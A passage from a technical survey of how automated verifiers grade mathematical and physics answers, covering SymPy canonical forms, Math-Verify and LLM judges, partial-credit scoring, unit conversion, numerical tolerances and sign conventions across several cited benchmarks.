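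It can be hard to tell which part of a verifier failed. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of correct answers that SymPy-based grading rejected. In the first, the reference answer is −4ni with an upright i, and the model wrote −4in with an italic one. The paper attributes the rejection to both the typeface and the order of the letters. The order is a doubtful explanation because SymPy treats ordinary multiplication as commutative, but a parser could easily read the upright i as the imaginary unit and the italic one as an unknown. In the second, a probability density, the paper attributes the rejection to the order of 1 + v² and the placement of constants, which SymPy also handles routinely. The two answers also state their conditions differently, one as "u > 0, v ∈ ℝ" and the other partly in words, which could have confused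 the parser. The third example includes the words "The generating function is" and a product that runs over n in one answer and over m in the other. A verifier needs a rule to recognize that renaming the index of a product doesn't change its value.

### Answers that are more than one expression

Subtraction settles whether two expressions are equal, but many answers are not single expressions, and each kind needs its own definition of sameness.

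Sets are the same if they have the same members, regardless of order or repetition. Math-Verify recognises that {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} is {1, 2, 3, 4}. When Hugging Face switched to it, scores rose most in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), which the company attributes to the many sets and matrices among the answers. But in Xin's test, Math-Verify's LaTeX setting still rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets, although most of the test's set answers were artificial.

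The notation (1, 2) is ambiguous because it can mean the numbers between 1 and 2 or a point in the plane. An interval can also be written as an inequality. Math-Verify accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference answer is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but by default it rejects the inequality when the reference answer is the interval. Hugging Face chose this default so that a model in training can't earn a reward by returning the inequality it was asked to solve.

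Two equations are equivalent if they have the same solutions. The equations 2x + 4y = 6 and x + 2y = 3 describe the same line, but subtracting the second from the first leaves x + 2y = 3, not 0 = 0. A verifier has to check whether one equation is a multiple of the other.

To grade a matrix, checking its shape and then each entry is enough if the question has only one correct matrix, but often there are several. If (1, 2) is an eigenvector of a matrix, so are (2, 4) and (−1, −2), and an entry-by-entry comparison with (1, 2) rejects both.

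A piecewise function has different formulas on different parts of its domain. To compare two of them, a verifier should split the number line at every breakpoint in either answer, compare the formulas on each piece, and then check the breakpoints themselves. Testing a handful of random points between −10 and 10 is unreliable because it will almost certainly miss a difference that occurs only at x = 0, or only between 0 and 0.001.

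Answers with free constants describe a family of functions. One student integrates 2 sin x cos x and gets sin²x + C, and another gets −½ cos 2x + C. Both are right, but their difference is ½ because C stands for a different number in each answer. Similarly, a differential equation may have the general solution Aeˣ + Be⁻ˣ, which is equivalent to C cosh x + D sinh x with C = A + B and D = A − B. SymPy treats the four constants as unrelated symbols, so the difference doesn't simplify to zero. The verifier has to check that every function in one family also appears in the other, and it has to distinguish free constants from given quantities, such as a known amplitude A.

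Quantum physics also uses quantities for which the order of multiplication matters. For the operator c, which removes an electron from a state, and c†, which adds one, the rule is cc† + c†c = 1. So cc† is the same answer as 1 − c†c but not the same as c†c. A grader that checks equivalence by substituting ordinary numbers would accept c†c as equal to cc†, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter for numbers, and for almost all values it would reject 1 − c†c.

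*CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025), a set of 50 research-level problems in condensed matter physics, solved this with a canonical form. Whoever writes a problem tells the parser which symbols don't commute. The program then uses rules like the one above to put the operators in a standard order, and SymPy compares the results. In one problem, the model must swap electrons for holes in a standard formula for interacting electrons. The swap replaces c†c with pp†, which the rule turns into 1 − p†p. This reverses the sign of one term, so a verifier without the rule could not match an answer that still contains pp† with the reference answer. The parser still failed on a few problems, which people had to grade.

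### Math-Verify against a language model

Aggarwal and colleagues also compared Math-Verify with o3, an OpenAI language model from 2025, on complicated answers: equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. They had two models solve problems with such answers and graded the responses with both verifiers. They then picked 200 cases on which the verifiers disagreed: 100 that only Math-Verify had accepted and 100 that only o3 had accepted. Two people judged each case independently, and the 168 cases on which they agreed make up a benchmark called Principia VerifyBench.

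o3 was right in 158 of the 168 cases, or 94.05%. Math-Verify was right in the other 10, or 5.95%. The second figure looks disastrous but contains no new information, because whenever two verifiers disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Like SCI-VerifyBench, the benchmark contains only disputed answers, so it doesn't show how often Math-Verify is wrong in general.

The published precision and recall imply that Math-Verify wrongly accepted 88 answers and wrongly rejected 70. The ratio results from how the answers were sampled, but the 88 wrong acceptances are surprising because rule-based verifiers seldom accepted a wrong answer in Huang and colleagues' study. That study used problems from mathematics tests, where the answers are mostly simpler. With matrices and piecewise functions, a parser has more chances to read only part of an answer and match that part to the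 reference, although Aggarwal and colleagues' figures don't show how many of the 88 happened this way.

A training experiment gives a better idea of how much the type of answer matters. Aggarwal and colleagues trained the same small model on two datasets with different verifiers and averaged its scores over several benchmarks. On a dataset with mostly numerical answers, the model reached 28.7 with Math-Verify as the verifier and 30.5 with GPT-OSS-120B, a difference of 1.8 points. On their own dataset of complicated answers, it reached 16.3 with Math-Verify and 31.8 with GPT-OSS-120B, a difference of 15.5 points. Part of the larger gap may exist because GPT-OSS-120B also produced the reference answers for that dataset, which could make it better at recognising matches.

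Language models can contradict themselves when judging which answers are equivalent, unlike a program that compares canonical forms. To choose those reference answers, Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B solve each problem eight times and then judge which answers were equivalent. Sometimes it judged that answer 1 matched answer 2 and that answer 2 matched answer 3, but that answer 1 did not match answer 3. They had to add a procedure to resolve these contradictions, and kept a problem only if at least five of the eight answers ended up in one group.

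### Partial credit for similar expressions

All the verifiers so far return a yes or a no. Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, a benchmark of 500 physics problems, proposed a score for how close an expression comes to the reference answer. They call it the expression edit distance score. SymPy first puts both expressions into what Qiu and colleagues call canonical forms, and a program draws each as a tree, with operations at the branching points and numbers and variables at the tips. The program then counts the fewest nodes it has to insert, delete or replace to turn the reference tree into the model's tree. Dividing this count by the number of nodes in the reference tree gives the relative distance r, and the score is

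- 100 if r = 0
- 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6
- 0 if r is larger

Inserting or deleting a whole branch of more than five nodes carries only 60% of the usual penalty, so that one missing term doesn't ruin the score.

One of the benchmark's answers is the tension 2mg + 4mv₀²/l, which can naturally be drawn as a tree with 14 nodes. If a model writes 3 instead of 4, one node differs, so r = 1/14 and the score is about 53. Qiu and colleagues want to give credit for near misses because these errors provide information about the model. They estimate that 500 problems scored this way separate models as well as about 1,500 graded right or wrong.

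The score measures similarity of form, so it depends on SymPy first rewriting equal answers in the same form. Richardson's theorem shows that no program can do this for every expression, and failures also occur with simple ones. In another PHYBench problem, three balls sit on a smooth table with a rope around them and a fourth ball on top. Each ball weighs P, and the problem asks for the tension in the rope. The reference answer is √6·P/18. A model answered P/(3√6), which is equal, as multiplying top and bottom by √6 shows. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, reports that PHYBench's grader scored this answer 0 out of 100.

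SymPy normally rewrites 1/√6 as √6/6 automatically, so the algebra should not have caused the error. The extraction, parsing, simplification or tree comparison could have gone wrong, and the score alone doesn't show which. A correct answer got 0 under a formula that gives about 53 points to an answer with a wrong coefficient.

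## Whether more algebraic steps make an answer harder to judge

A language model that compares two expressions usually writes out the algebra line by line and can make a mistake on any line, so longer transformations give it more chances to go wrong. This is one way Zheng and colleagues could be right about mathematics and physics. The idea is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly on mathematical answers, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

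### How small errors would compound

Suppose a verifier tries to turn a model's answer into the reference answer. It has to find a series of valid rewrites that leads from one to the other and carry out each rewrite correctly. If it gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets t steps right with probability pᵗ. At 97% per step, it completes eight steps 78% of the time, and its success rate drops below half at 23 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show how much a small improvement in per-step accuracy matters. At 99% per step, the success rate drops below half at 69 steps instead of 23.

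The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the verifier never notices and repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a plan by having them look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, so the formula overestimated their accuracy. Seeing earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models trained to reason before answering. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one go and be right at least 80% of the time. Under the formula, that is about one mistake in 10,000 steps, so eight such steps would all be correct 99.9% of the time.

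Algebra is harder than keeping a running total of two-digit numbers, and it also involves choosing what to do next. *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software* (2026) describes a test in which models rewrote formulas to reduce rounding errors. Of the rewrites that passed a structural check, only 15.7% to 55.6% were equivalent to the original formula, depending on the model.

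However, a verifier can judge an answer correctly without working out the steps that lead to it. In one example from *Equality Saturation Guided by Large Language Models* (2025), simplifying an expression takes 13 rewrites. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave the correct result but could not produce a valid chain of rewrites leading to it.

Compounding should also produce mostly false negatives. A slip in rewriting a correct answer nearly always leads to a mismatch, so the verifier rejects it, but a slip in rewriting a wrong answer will rarely turn it into the reference answer. As derivations get longer, false negatives should therefore become more common, while false positives should hardly change. *Proving Equivalence Between Complex Expressions Using Graph-to-Sequence Neural Models* (2021) describes an extreme case. A neural network proposes a series of rewrites and ordinary code checks it,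 so the system can miss an equivalence but never accepts a false one.

Some developers penalise long derivations on purpose. The grading prompt in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) instructs the verifier to reject an answer if the transformation needs "multiple non-obvious steps". A verifier that follows this instruction will reject some correct answers even if it can do the algebra.

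### GPT-5 on rewritten answers

GPT-5 scored below 50% on SCI-VerifyBench's rewritten answers in mathematics and physics, and these answers seem to account for most of its mistakes in both subjects. If Zheng and colleagues calculated these scores from all 150 rewritten answers in each subject, GPT-5 misjudged at least 76 of them in each. It made 87 mistakes in mathematics, so at most 11 would be on the 350 real responses, and its accuracy on those would be at least 96.9%. In physics, the rewritten answers would account for at least 76 of its 127 mistakes.

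Rewriting seems to be what made mathematics hard for GPT-5 to judge on this benchmark, but probably not because of the number of steps. Most of the rewrites that Zheng and colleagues suggested to the models are single transformations, such as expanding a square, splitting a fraction or changing 1/2 to 0.5. A verifier that is 97% reliable on each step would need 23 steps before its overall reliability fell below 50%.

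Some of the suggested rewrites are also inexact. The instructions replace sin x with x − x³/3!, and (x + 1)² with 1 + 2x when x is small. One worked example starts from x² − 1 = 0, substitutes x = cos θ and arrives at cos²θ − sin²θ = 0, although the substitution gives −sin²θ = 0. A verifier judging such items has to decide whether an approximation counts as the same answer, or spot a mistake in a single line. The human experts counted two answers as equivalent if they could transform one into the other, but that rule leaves unclear whether an approximation counts.

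A score below 50% is a sign of something other than random slips, because tossing a coin would do better. Slips that compound over many steps could produce such a score if most of the rewritten answers were correct and GPT-5 rejected most of the correct ones. But Zheng and colleagues also favoured items on which the experts had disagreed with other language models, and GPT-5 may tend to judge answers as those models do. The team's own verifiers, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, did much better on the rewritten answers after training on similar data. It seems more likely that training taught them which rewrites the experts accept than that it made them better than GPT-5 at long algebra.

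### Whether reasoning and size help

Zheng and colleagues found that models of several sizes judged more accurately when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, which fits the compounding argument. When Sinha and colleagues made models answer immediately, even large ones like DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. But writing things down also helps with tasks that involve no algebra, such as comparing two long sequences.

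If long derivations were the main difficulty, larger models and models trained to reason at length should also do clearly better. The table gives the percentage accuracy on SCI-VerifyBench of models from one family, all of which could reason before giving a verdict.

| Verifier | Mathematics | Physics | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.2 | 59.8 | 1,467 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 61.6 | 1,033 |
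| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 75.4 | 63.6 | 685 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 76.2 | 64.4 | 1,715 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 76.4 | 61.0 | 4,601 |

The largest model has nearly sixty times as many parameters as the smallest, but it scores only 3.2 points higher in mathematics and 1.2 higher in physics. The two 30B models differ mainly in that one was trained to reason at length, and that one scores only 0.8 points higher in each subject. The gap is larger between OpenAI's open models, where GPT-oss-120B scores 7.8 points higher than GPT-oss-20B in mathematics and 13.6 higher in physics. But the smaller model's score depends heavily on the prompt, so size may not explain the whole gap.

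Zheng and colleagues explain the flat results by saying that judging answers takes subject knowledge and "only brief reasoning". They also found that training a verifier on long chains of reasoning worked no better than training it on short ones. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that complex transformations are the main reason for the low scores in mathematics and physics, because longer reasoning should have helped if the disputed answers needed long derivations.

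The benchmark may understate the advantage of larger models. Zheng and colleagues filtered the answers with five models of 20 to 72 billion parameters, and a small model might have failed on many of the answers they removed.

*U-MATH* (Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues, 2024) includes μ-MATH, a verifier benchmark of 1,084 solutions to 271 university-level problems that experts considered hard to grade. Its items were not selected by disagreement between models. Verifiers are scored by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 90.1, while no model without reasoning training exceeded 81.5. Training to reason can therefore help a great deal in grading mathematical answers, although two other reasoning models scored only about 80 and 81.

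Two other results from μ-MATH are harder to explain by slips in algebra. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved slightly more of the text problems than the general Qwen2.5-7B (53.0% against 50.4%) but scored lower as a verifier (61.9 against 69.3). Also, if slips compounded over many steps, models should reject correct solutions more often than they accept wrong ones. GPT-4o fits this pattern, accepting 70% of correct solutions and rejecting 86% of wrong ones, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 81% of correct solutions and rejected only 67% of wrong ones.

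### Long to rewrite, quick to evaluate

One problem in μ-MATH asks for an integral. With u standing for 10x, the reference answer is

cot⁴u/42 + cot⁶u/63 + C

and a model answered

(2 − 3 sin²u)/(126 sin⁶u) + C

Both answers are right. A verifier can show this by replacing cot²u with 1/sin²u − 1, expanding a square and a cube, collecting the terms and splitting the model's fraction in two. The expressions differ by 1/126, which the free constant absorbs. The rewriting takes about eight steps, depending on how one counts.

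A verifier can also leave out C and evaluate both expressions at u = 90°, 45° and 30°. Multiplied by 126, the reference answer's values are 0, 5 and 81, and the model's are −1, 4 and 80. They differ by 1 each time, which is good evidence that the answers match, provided the verifier checks for a constant difference rather than a difference of zero.

How hard it is to evaluate two expressions numerically depends on their length, not on how many rewrites separate them. A long derivation is therefore difficult for a verifier that rewrites but often easy for one that evaluates. Part of the difficulty that Zheng and colleagues attribute to mathematics and physics may come from how the verifier checks answers. They prompted verifiers to check the algebra step by step and, if uncertain, to test numerically at several points, so the scores reflect a mixture of both methods. The verifiers also had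 no calculator, so they could make arithmetic errors too.

### CoSineVerifier and its calculator

Feng and colleagues gave a model with 4 billion parameters a Python interpreter and a tool for converting units. The resulting verifier, CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B, first determines whether to use a tool. If so, it writes a short program or a conversion request, receives the output and then gives its verdict. In one example, the problem is to find how long a block takes to slide down a moving wedge. The reference answer is √(1604(2 + √3)/505) seconds, and a model answered 8√(5 + 2.5√3)/5. The verifier's program printed 3.44 for the reference answer and 4.89 for the model's, so the verifier rejected the model's answer without doing any algebra.

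Feng and colleagues chose these tools after analysing 63,374 responses on which verifiers had disagreed. They used Qwen3-32B to name the type of error in each case and o3 to summarise the results in 15 classes. The largest were calculation inaccuracy (25.1%), failure to match a reference such as a sequence (19.6%), format errors (16.1%) and incomplete answers (16.0%). Incorrect simplification accounted for only 2.9%, which at face value suggests that arithmetic causes far more errors than algebra.

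But the classification gives little information about how the verifiers went wrong. The prompt gave Qwen3-32B the verifier's incorrect verdict, which was just the word "correct" or "incorrect", without the reasoning behind it. Most of the classes also describe faults in the answer itself. Calculation inaccuracy, for instance, means that the final number is wrong. In many of these cases, the verifier may have overlooked a wrong number rather than made a mistake in its own calculation. The cases also come from many subjects, with only 14% labelled as mathematics.

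Feng and colleagues trained the verifier in two stages, first on 8,523 examples, some with tool calls and some without, and then by reinforcement learning on 9,456 difficult cases. In the second stage, the reward was 1 for a correct verdict without a tool, 1.5 for a correct verdict with one, and −0.5 for a wrong verdict without one. During this stage, accuracy on cases where the verifier used a tool rose from 76.9% to 90.0%. Some of this rise may have come from a change in which cases involved a tool, because the verifier chooses when to call one and the reward encouraged calls even when the answer was easy to judge.

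The next table compares it with models that had no tools. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is the model Feng and colleagues started from, and CoSineVerifier-32B is a larger verifier they trained to give a verdict immediately.

| Verifier | VerifyBench (Yan) | VerifyBench (Yan), hard set | SCI-VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.6 | 91.9 | 89.7 |
| o3 | 96.1 | 88.7 | 87.5 |
| CoSineVerifier-32B | 95.7 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
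| Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 | 94.4 | 87.7 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 94.7 | 84.1 | 82.4 |

A small model with a calculator beat much larger models without one, as one would expect if the method of checking matters. It also wrote less than half as much as o3 on average. But Feng and colleagues do not report training the same small model on the same cases without tools, so we can't tell from the table how much of its 7.3-point gain on SCI-VerifyBench came from the tools. Training alone can achieve a lot, since Zheng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter verifier reached 85.4% on that benchmark without tools.

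A tool also can't correct a bad input. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, the model's answer was −7.00 kJ/mol, but the verifier asked the tool to convert 7.0, without the minus sign. The verifier still reached the right verdict because the converted number was far from the reference answer.

### Experiments that vary the number of steps

The closest direct test concerns computer programs. In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) made one to five random changes to pairs of programs and asked models whether the two programs in each pair would always produce the same output. Some changes, such as renaming a variable throughout, preserved the program's behaviour. After changes of this kind, GPT-5.1's accuracy on 200 pairs of identical programs fell from 100% to 90.5%.

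If each change independently carried the same risk of error, a reliability of about 97% per change would explain that drop. But one especially confusing type of change could also explain it, and the main results combine pairs with different numbers of changes. Oza and colleagues also tested pairs of correct programs that solve the same task in different ways. GPT-5.1 recognised only 57.1% of these pairs as equivalent before any changes and 54.8% afterwards, so the original difference between the programs mattered far more than the added changes.

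*Simplifying Polylogarithms with Machine Learning* (2022) describes a task closer to algebra, in which a small model was trained to simplify expressions that a program had scrambled by applying random identities. The model did worse when the program had applied more identities, but those expressions also tended to be longer, and length alone could make them harder to simplify.

An experiment on answer grading would have to separate the number of algebraic steps from the complexity of the expression. A program could start with a simple expression and apply 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 rewrites from a fixed list, keeping only results of similar length. The results should also have similar nesting depth, which *Combining Symbolic Expressions and Black-box Function Evaluations in Neural Programs* (2018) treats as a rough measure of complexity. The number of rewrites can overstate the distance between two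 expressions, because there may be a shorter route. In *Learning to Prove Trigonometric Identities* (2022), one identity took five transformations to create but only three steps to prove. The experimenters would therefore need to search for the shortest route between each pair of expressions.

Each equivalent pair would need a counterpart with one changed coefficient, so that a verifier couldn't score well by accepting everything. The same verifier would then judge every pair by rewriting only, by evaluating without tools, and by evaluating with code. If the number of steps between two expressions matters in itself, accuracy should fall as that number grows when the verifier rewrites, mostly because it rejects more correct answers, but stay nearly flat when it uses code. Giving the verifier the same expressions once as mathematics and once as physics, with the variables renamed, would show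 whether the subject itself makes any difference.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) offers a partial model for this. It tests how well language models solve algebra problems that vary along nine dimensions of complexity, and SymPy checks the generated problems. It uses 50 problems per level, which is too few to detect small differences in grading accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points with 50 problems and 1.3 with 1,000.

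## Units, approximations and conventions in physics answers

Verifiers scored lower in physics than in mathematics on SCI-VerifyBench, and long algebra is unlikely to explain the difference. Physics answers also describe measurable quantities, which gives a verifier more to get wrong. For example, 7.16 mm and 0.00716 m are the same length, although the numbers differ. Answers can also match in number and dimension but differ in meaning, as one gray and one sievert of radiation do.

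### Units and dimensions

To compare two quantities, a verifier has to convert them to the same unit. This is possible only if they have the same dimension, meaning the same combination of length, mass, time and other basic quantities, so metres cannot be converted to seconds.

Two different quantities can have the same dimension. The gray measures the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue. The sievert has the same dimension but weights that energy by how harmful the type of radiation is. The weight for alpha particles is 20, so 1 gray of alpha radiation corresponds to 20 sieverts, but a program that checks only dimensions would accept 1 sievert as equal to 1 gray. The grader in *MedPhysBench*, a benchmark of medical physics calculations (Nusrat, 2026), treats gray and sievert as different quantities and converts other units with a Python library. In tests, it accepted all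 7,334 answers that gave the right value in an equivalent unit and rejected all 8,234 that gave the reference value in an incompatible unit. Ordinary code can therefore convert units easily, as long as the answer states one.

Temperature needs extra care, because 20 °C is 293.15 K but a rise of 20 °C is a rise of 20 K. The percentage difference between two temperatures also depends on the scale. An answer of 310 K is 3.3% above a reference of 300 K, but in Celsius these are 36.85 and 26.85, a difference of 37%. A grader with a 5% tolerance would accept the answer in kelvin and reject it in Celsius. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a grader for atmospheric science problems that converts both answers to a common form before comparing them. The verdict then doesn't depend on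 the unit of the model's answer, but it still depends on the scale used in the common form.

Developers disagree about how to grade answers with a missing or wrong unit. Feng and colleagues instructed their verifier to accept a correct number without a unit, which makes sense if the prompt told models to leave the unit out. *Physics-R1* (2026) describes a training reward that adds 0.15 if SymPy recognises every unit in the response, even if they are the wrong units. The total reward is capped at 1, which a correct answer already earns, so the bonus mostly affects wrong answers.

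*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, uses a much looser rule. Its grader ignores the written unit and accepts a number that differs from the correct one by certain conversion factors, including 60, 100, 1,000 and 3,600. It therefore accepts 5 kN for 5,000 N, but it would also accept 7.16 m for 7.16 mm.

### Rounding, constants and tolerance

A reported speed of 3.5 m/s usually means a value between 3.45 and 3.55. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that language models grading against a reference answer of 3.5 m/s were often inconsistent about accepting 3.51 m/s or the same speed written as 351 cm/s, and that a model's reward could depend on how precisely it wrote a well-known constant. For example, a stone that falls for two seconds reaches 19.6 m/s if the acceleration due to gravity is 9.8 m/s², and 20 m/s if a student rounds that to 10.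 These results differ by 2%, so they would count as different answers under *Physics-R1*'s 1% tolerance but as matching under the 5% that Ran and colleagues allow.

Another drawback of tolerance is that matches are not transitive. With a 5% tolerance, 104 matches a reference of 100, and 108 matches a reference of 104, but 108 does not match a reference of 100. Matches are not always symmetric either. An answer of 100 is 4.9% below a reference of 105.2 and passes, but an answer of 105.2 is 5.2% above a reference of 100 and fails.

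If two polynomials each equal a third, they equal each other, so a program can group equal polynomials by their canonical forms. Canonical forms can't reproduce a tolerance that matches 100 with 104 and 104 with 108, but not 100 with 108. Each matching pair would need the same form, so 100 and 108 would match too. The language model that gave Aggarwal and colleagues contradictory matches may have made mistakes, but a verifier that applied such a tolerance consistently would produce the same pattern.

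Nusrat set the tolerance by measuring how much rounding could affect each type of calculation. He changed the decimal inputs of 300 problems by up to 0.05%, repeated this 20 times per problem, and recorded the largest change in each answer. He then took a value that covered 99% of the problems, added the rounding of the final answer, and chose the smallest of five standard tolerances that was large enough. The result was 1% for most calculations, 0.5% for calibrating a treatment beam and 2% for radioactive decay. (For *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), experts instead set a range for each problem.)

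Even with a carefully chosen tolerance, a grader accepts some answers based on wrong physics. Nusrat listed 97 mistakes that a physicist could make, such as leaving out a correction factor, and calculated the wrong answers each would produce at every difficulty level where it could occur. When a mistake typically changed the answer by at least twice the tolerance, the grader rejected between 71% and 100% of the wrong answers. When the typical change was smaller than the tolerance, it rejected at most 48%. In the hardest calibration problems, it accepted every answer that left out either of two small corrections for the measuring equipment, even though leaving them out breaks the official protocol.

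Gull and colleagues let the tolerance depend on how many digits an answer has. A value passes if it is within 0.2% of the reference, or within one unit in the last digit of either number. For the model's last digit, this allowance is capped at 1% of the reference, so that a model cannot gain much by rounding heavily. If the reference is 12.47, an answer of 12.4 passes because it is off by 0.07 and one unit in its last digit is 0.1. An answer of 12.40 is the same number stated more precisely, but it fails because the limits are then 0.01 for the last digit and about 0.025 for the 0.2% rule. The rule accepts 12.4 even though 12.47 rounds to 12.5. Requiring correct rounding would change a model's score by up to 2.6 points.

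The exact tolerance seems to matter little when a question supplies everything needed for the calculation. Of the 22,635 numerical answers that Gull and colleagues' grader accepted, 93.1% were within 0.2% of the reference and only 0.4% were more than 1% away. Ran and colleagues regraded answers to 670 problems from another atmospheric science benchmark and found that raising the tolerance from 5% to 20% increased scores by only 1.9 to 3.4 points, because most wrong answers were far off. These results are less informative about textbook questions that leave the solver to choose a value for gravity or another constant.

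### Approximations that hold only in one regime

Physicists often replace an exact formula with a simpler one that works under certain conditions. For small x, measured in radians, x − x³/6 is close to sin x. It is too low by 0.05% at x = 0.5, but by 27% at x = 2. The error grows because the first omitted term, x⁵/120, is 1,024 times larger at x = 2 than at x = 0.5. Judging whether the two expressions are interchangeable requires knowing which values x can take and how much error is acceptable.

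The period of a pendulum, the time it takes to swing out and back, shows how approximations affect grading. The usual formula is 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. Its derivation replaces sin θ with θ in the equation of motion, where θ is the angle from the vertical, so it holds for small swings. For a pendulum one metre long, the formula gives 2.01 seconds. The actual period is 2.04 seconds if the pendulum is released at 30°, so the formula's value is about 1.7% too low. For a release at 90°, it is about 15% too low.

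For the 30° pendulum, 2.01 seconds is therefore correct if the question asks for the small-angle approximation, but wrong if it asks for the period to three significant figures. A textbook may also mention 30° and still use the small-angle formula in its answer key. A grader with a 1% tolerance would then reject a more accurate answer than the book's. A 5% tolerance would avoid this, but it would also accept 2.01 when the question tests whether the solver notices that 30° is too large for the approximation.

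Ran and colleagues designed problems to test this kind of judgement. In one problem, two balls with a diameter of 4 cm start with their centres 8 cm apart on a frictionless surface and move directly towards each other. The Earth's rotation deflects them slightly, and the model has to find the speed at which they just miss. If S is the starting distance, d the diameter and f a number that depends on latitude, the correct speed is f(S² − d²)/(4d). A common shortcut assumes a small deflection and gives fS²/(4d), which is 33% too high here because S is only twice d. Nine model configurations gave the shortcut's answer in 18 of 27 attempts.

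The two formulas also show why a verifier needs the numbers in the question. The ratio of the shortcut to the correct speed is S²/(S² − d²), which falls below 1.05 once the balls start more than about 4.6 diameters apart. At ten diameters, the shortcut is only 1% too high, and a grader with a 5% tolerance would accept it. It is easy to see that the formulas differ, but harder to decide whether the difference matters in the situation described.

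### Signs, frames and symbols

A convention is a choice that nature does not determine but that physicists have to share to understand each other. If a beam sags by 3 mm, an engineer who counts upwards as positive reports a deflection of −3 mm, while another may report 3 mm. Gull and colleagues handle this by ignoring signs. Checking signs would have lowered 310 of their verdicts.

But some questions test whether the sign is right. In another of Ran and colleagues' problems, the air gets warmer towards the east and an "eastward wind" brings in cooler air from the west, so the temperature falls by 0.001 °C per second. Meteorologists use "east wind" for a wind from the east, which would make the temperature rise at the same rate. Models gave the positive value in 8 of 27 attempts, and a grader that ignored signs would have accepted it.

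Ran and colleagues instead store a list of accepted values for each quantity. An answer passes if it is within 5% of at least one of them. The list includes both values when two sign conventions are legitimate, but only one when the question fixes the direction. This is safer than ignoring signs, but someone has to anticipate every legitimate alternative.

The next table shows how three graders' published rules would treat the same answers.

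| Reference answer | Model's answer | Nusrat, 1% tolerance | Ran and colleagues | Gull and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s | 351 cm/s | accept | accept | accept |
| 100 m | 104 m | reject | accept | reject |
| 7.16 mm | 7.16 m | reject | reject | accept |
| −5.0 m/s | 5.0 m/s | reject | accept only if listed | accept |

The same answers from a model could therefore get different scores from different graders. The effect may be small, since Gull and colleagues found that stricter rules for signs, units and multi-part answers changed no model's score by more than 0.8 points. But their problems come from templates that specify most of the details, which leaves less room for graders to disagree.

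The frame of reference is another convention. Ran and colleagues ask for the speed of a rotating column of air after it expands, measured in a frame that does not rotate with the Earth. The answer in that frame is 1.823 m/s. Relative to the ground it is −5.469 m/s, which describes the same motion but does not answer the question. A verifier that accepted any correct description of the motion would wrongly accept −5.469 m/s.

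Particle physicists often use natural units, in which the speed of light c equals 1, so the energy of a particle at rest is m instead of mc². SymPy would treat c as an unknown and report that the two expressions differ. Setting c to 1 in both answers fixes this, but mc³ also becomes m and would pass, although it is not an energy. A careful verifier would use dimensions to restore the missing factors, since c² is the only power of c that turns a mass into an energy.

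Symbols can be ambiguous too. Many physicists write the Boltzmann constant as k_B, but others write k, which can also stand for the stiffness of a spring or the number of waves in a given length. In *StudyBench*, a physics benchmark, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked answers with a rule-based verifier and sent those it rejected to a language model. The rules accepted 739 answers, and the language model accepted another 1,753. If all those verdicts are right, the rules accepted only 29.65% of the correct answers. The answers they missed included k written for k_B, rearranged formulas and numbers within the tolerance. Chen and colleagues do not report how many there were of each, so most of the misses could have come from algebra or from conventions.

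Official standards can also conflict. To calibrate a treatment beam, physicists correct for the temperature of the air in the detector. The American protocol that Nusrat used sets the reference temperature at 22 °C, while the International Atomic Energy Agency uses 20 °C. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, once used 20 °C, which changed the result by about 0.7%, slightly more than the 0.5% tolerance. The question named the American protocol, so the answer was wrong. If a question omits an assumption that readers need and cannot infer, Ansari and colleagues blame the benchmark rather than the model or the grader.

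### The disputed standard in SCI-VerifyBench

Approximation raises a problem for Zheng and colleagues' explanation of the low scores. They list Taylor expansion alongside factorising, but cutting off a Taylor series after a few terms changes an expression's value, which factorising never does. A grader judging the truncated series must therefore decide how much error is acceptable.

Zheng and colleagues did not use one consistent standard for approximations. Their rewriting instructions allowed a Taylor series cut off after two terms and decimal values for π and e. The experts' labels depended on whether two answers "can be transformed into each other", a rule that does not mention approximations. The verifiers' instructions mention algebraic equivalence, decimals and rounding tolerance, but not Taylor series or the size of the tolerance.

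Replacing π with 3.14159 changes a number by less than one part in a million, which any reasonable rounding tolerance covers. Replacing a function with a truncated Taylor series can change its value much more. Suppose the reference answer is sin x, the rewritten answer is x − x³/6, and the question does not limit x. The instructions suggest testing expressions at several points, and a verifier that tries x = 2 will find a 27% difference and reject the answer. An expert might regard a Taylor expansion as a transformation and label the answer correct. The benchmark would then count the verifier's verdict as a mistake, even though the verifier followed its instructions.

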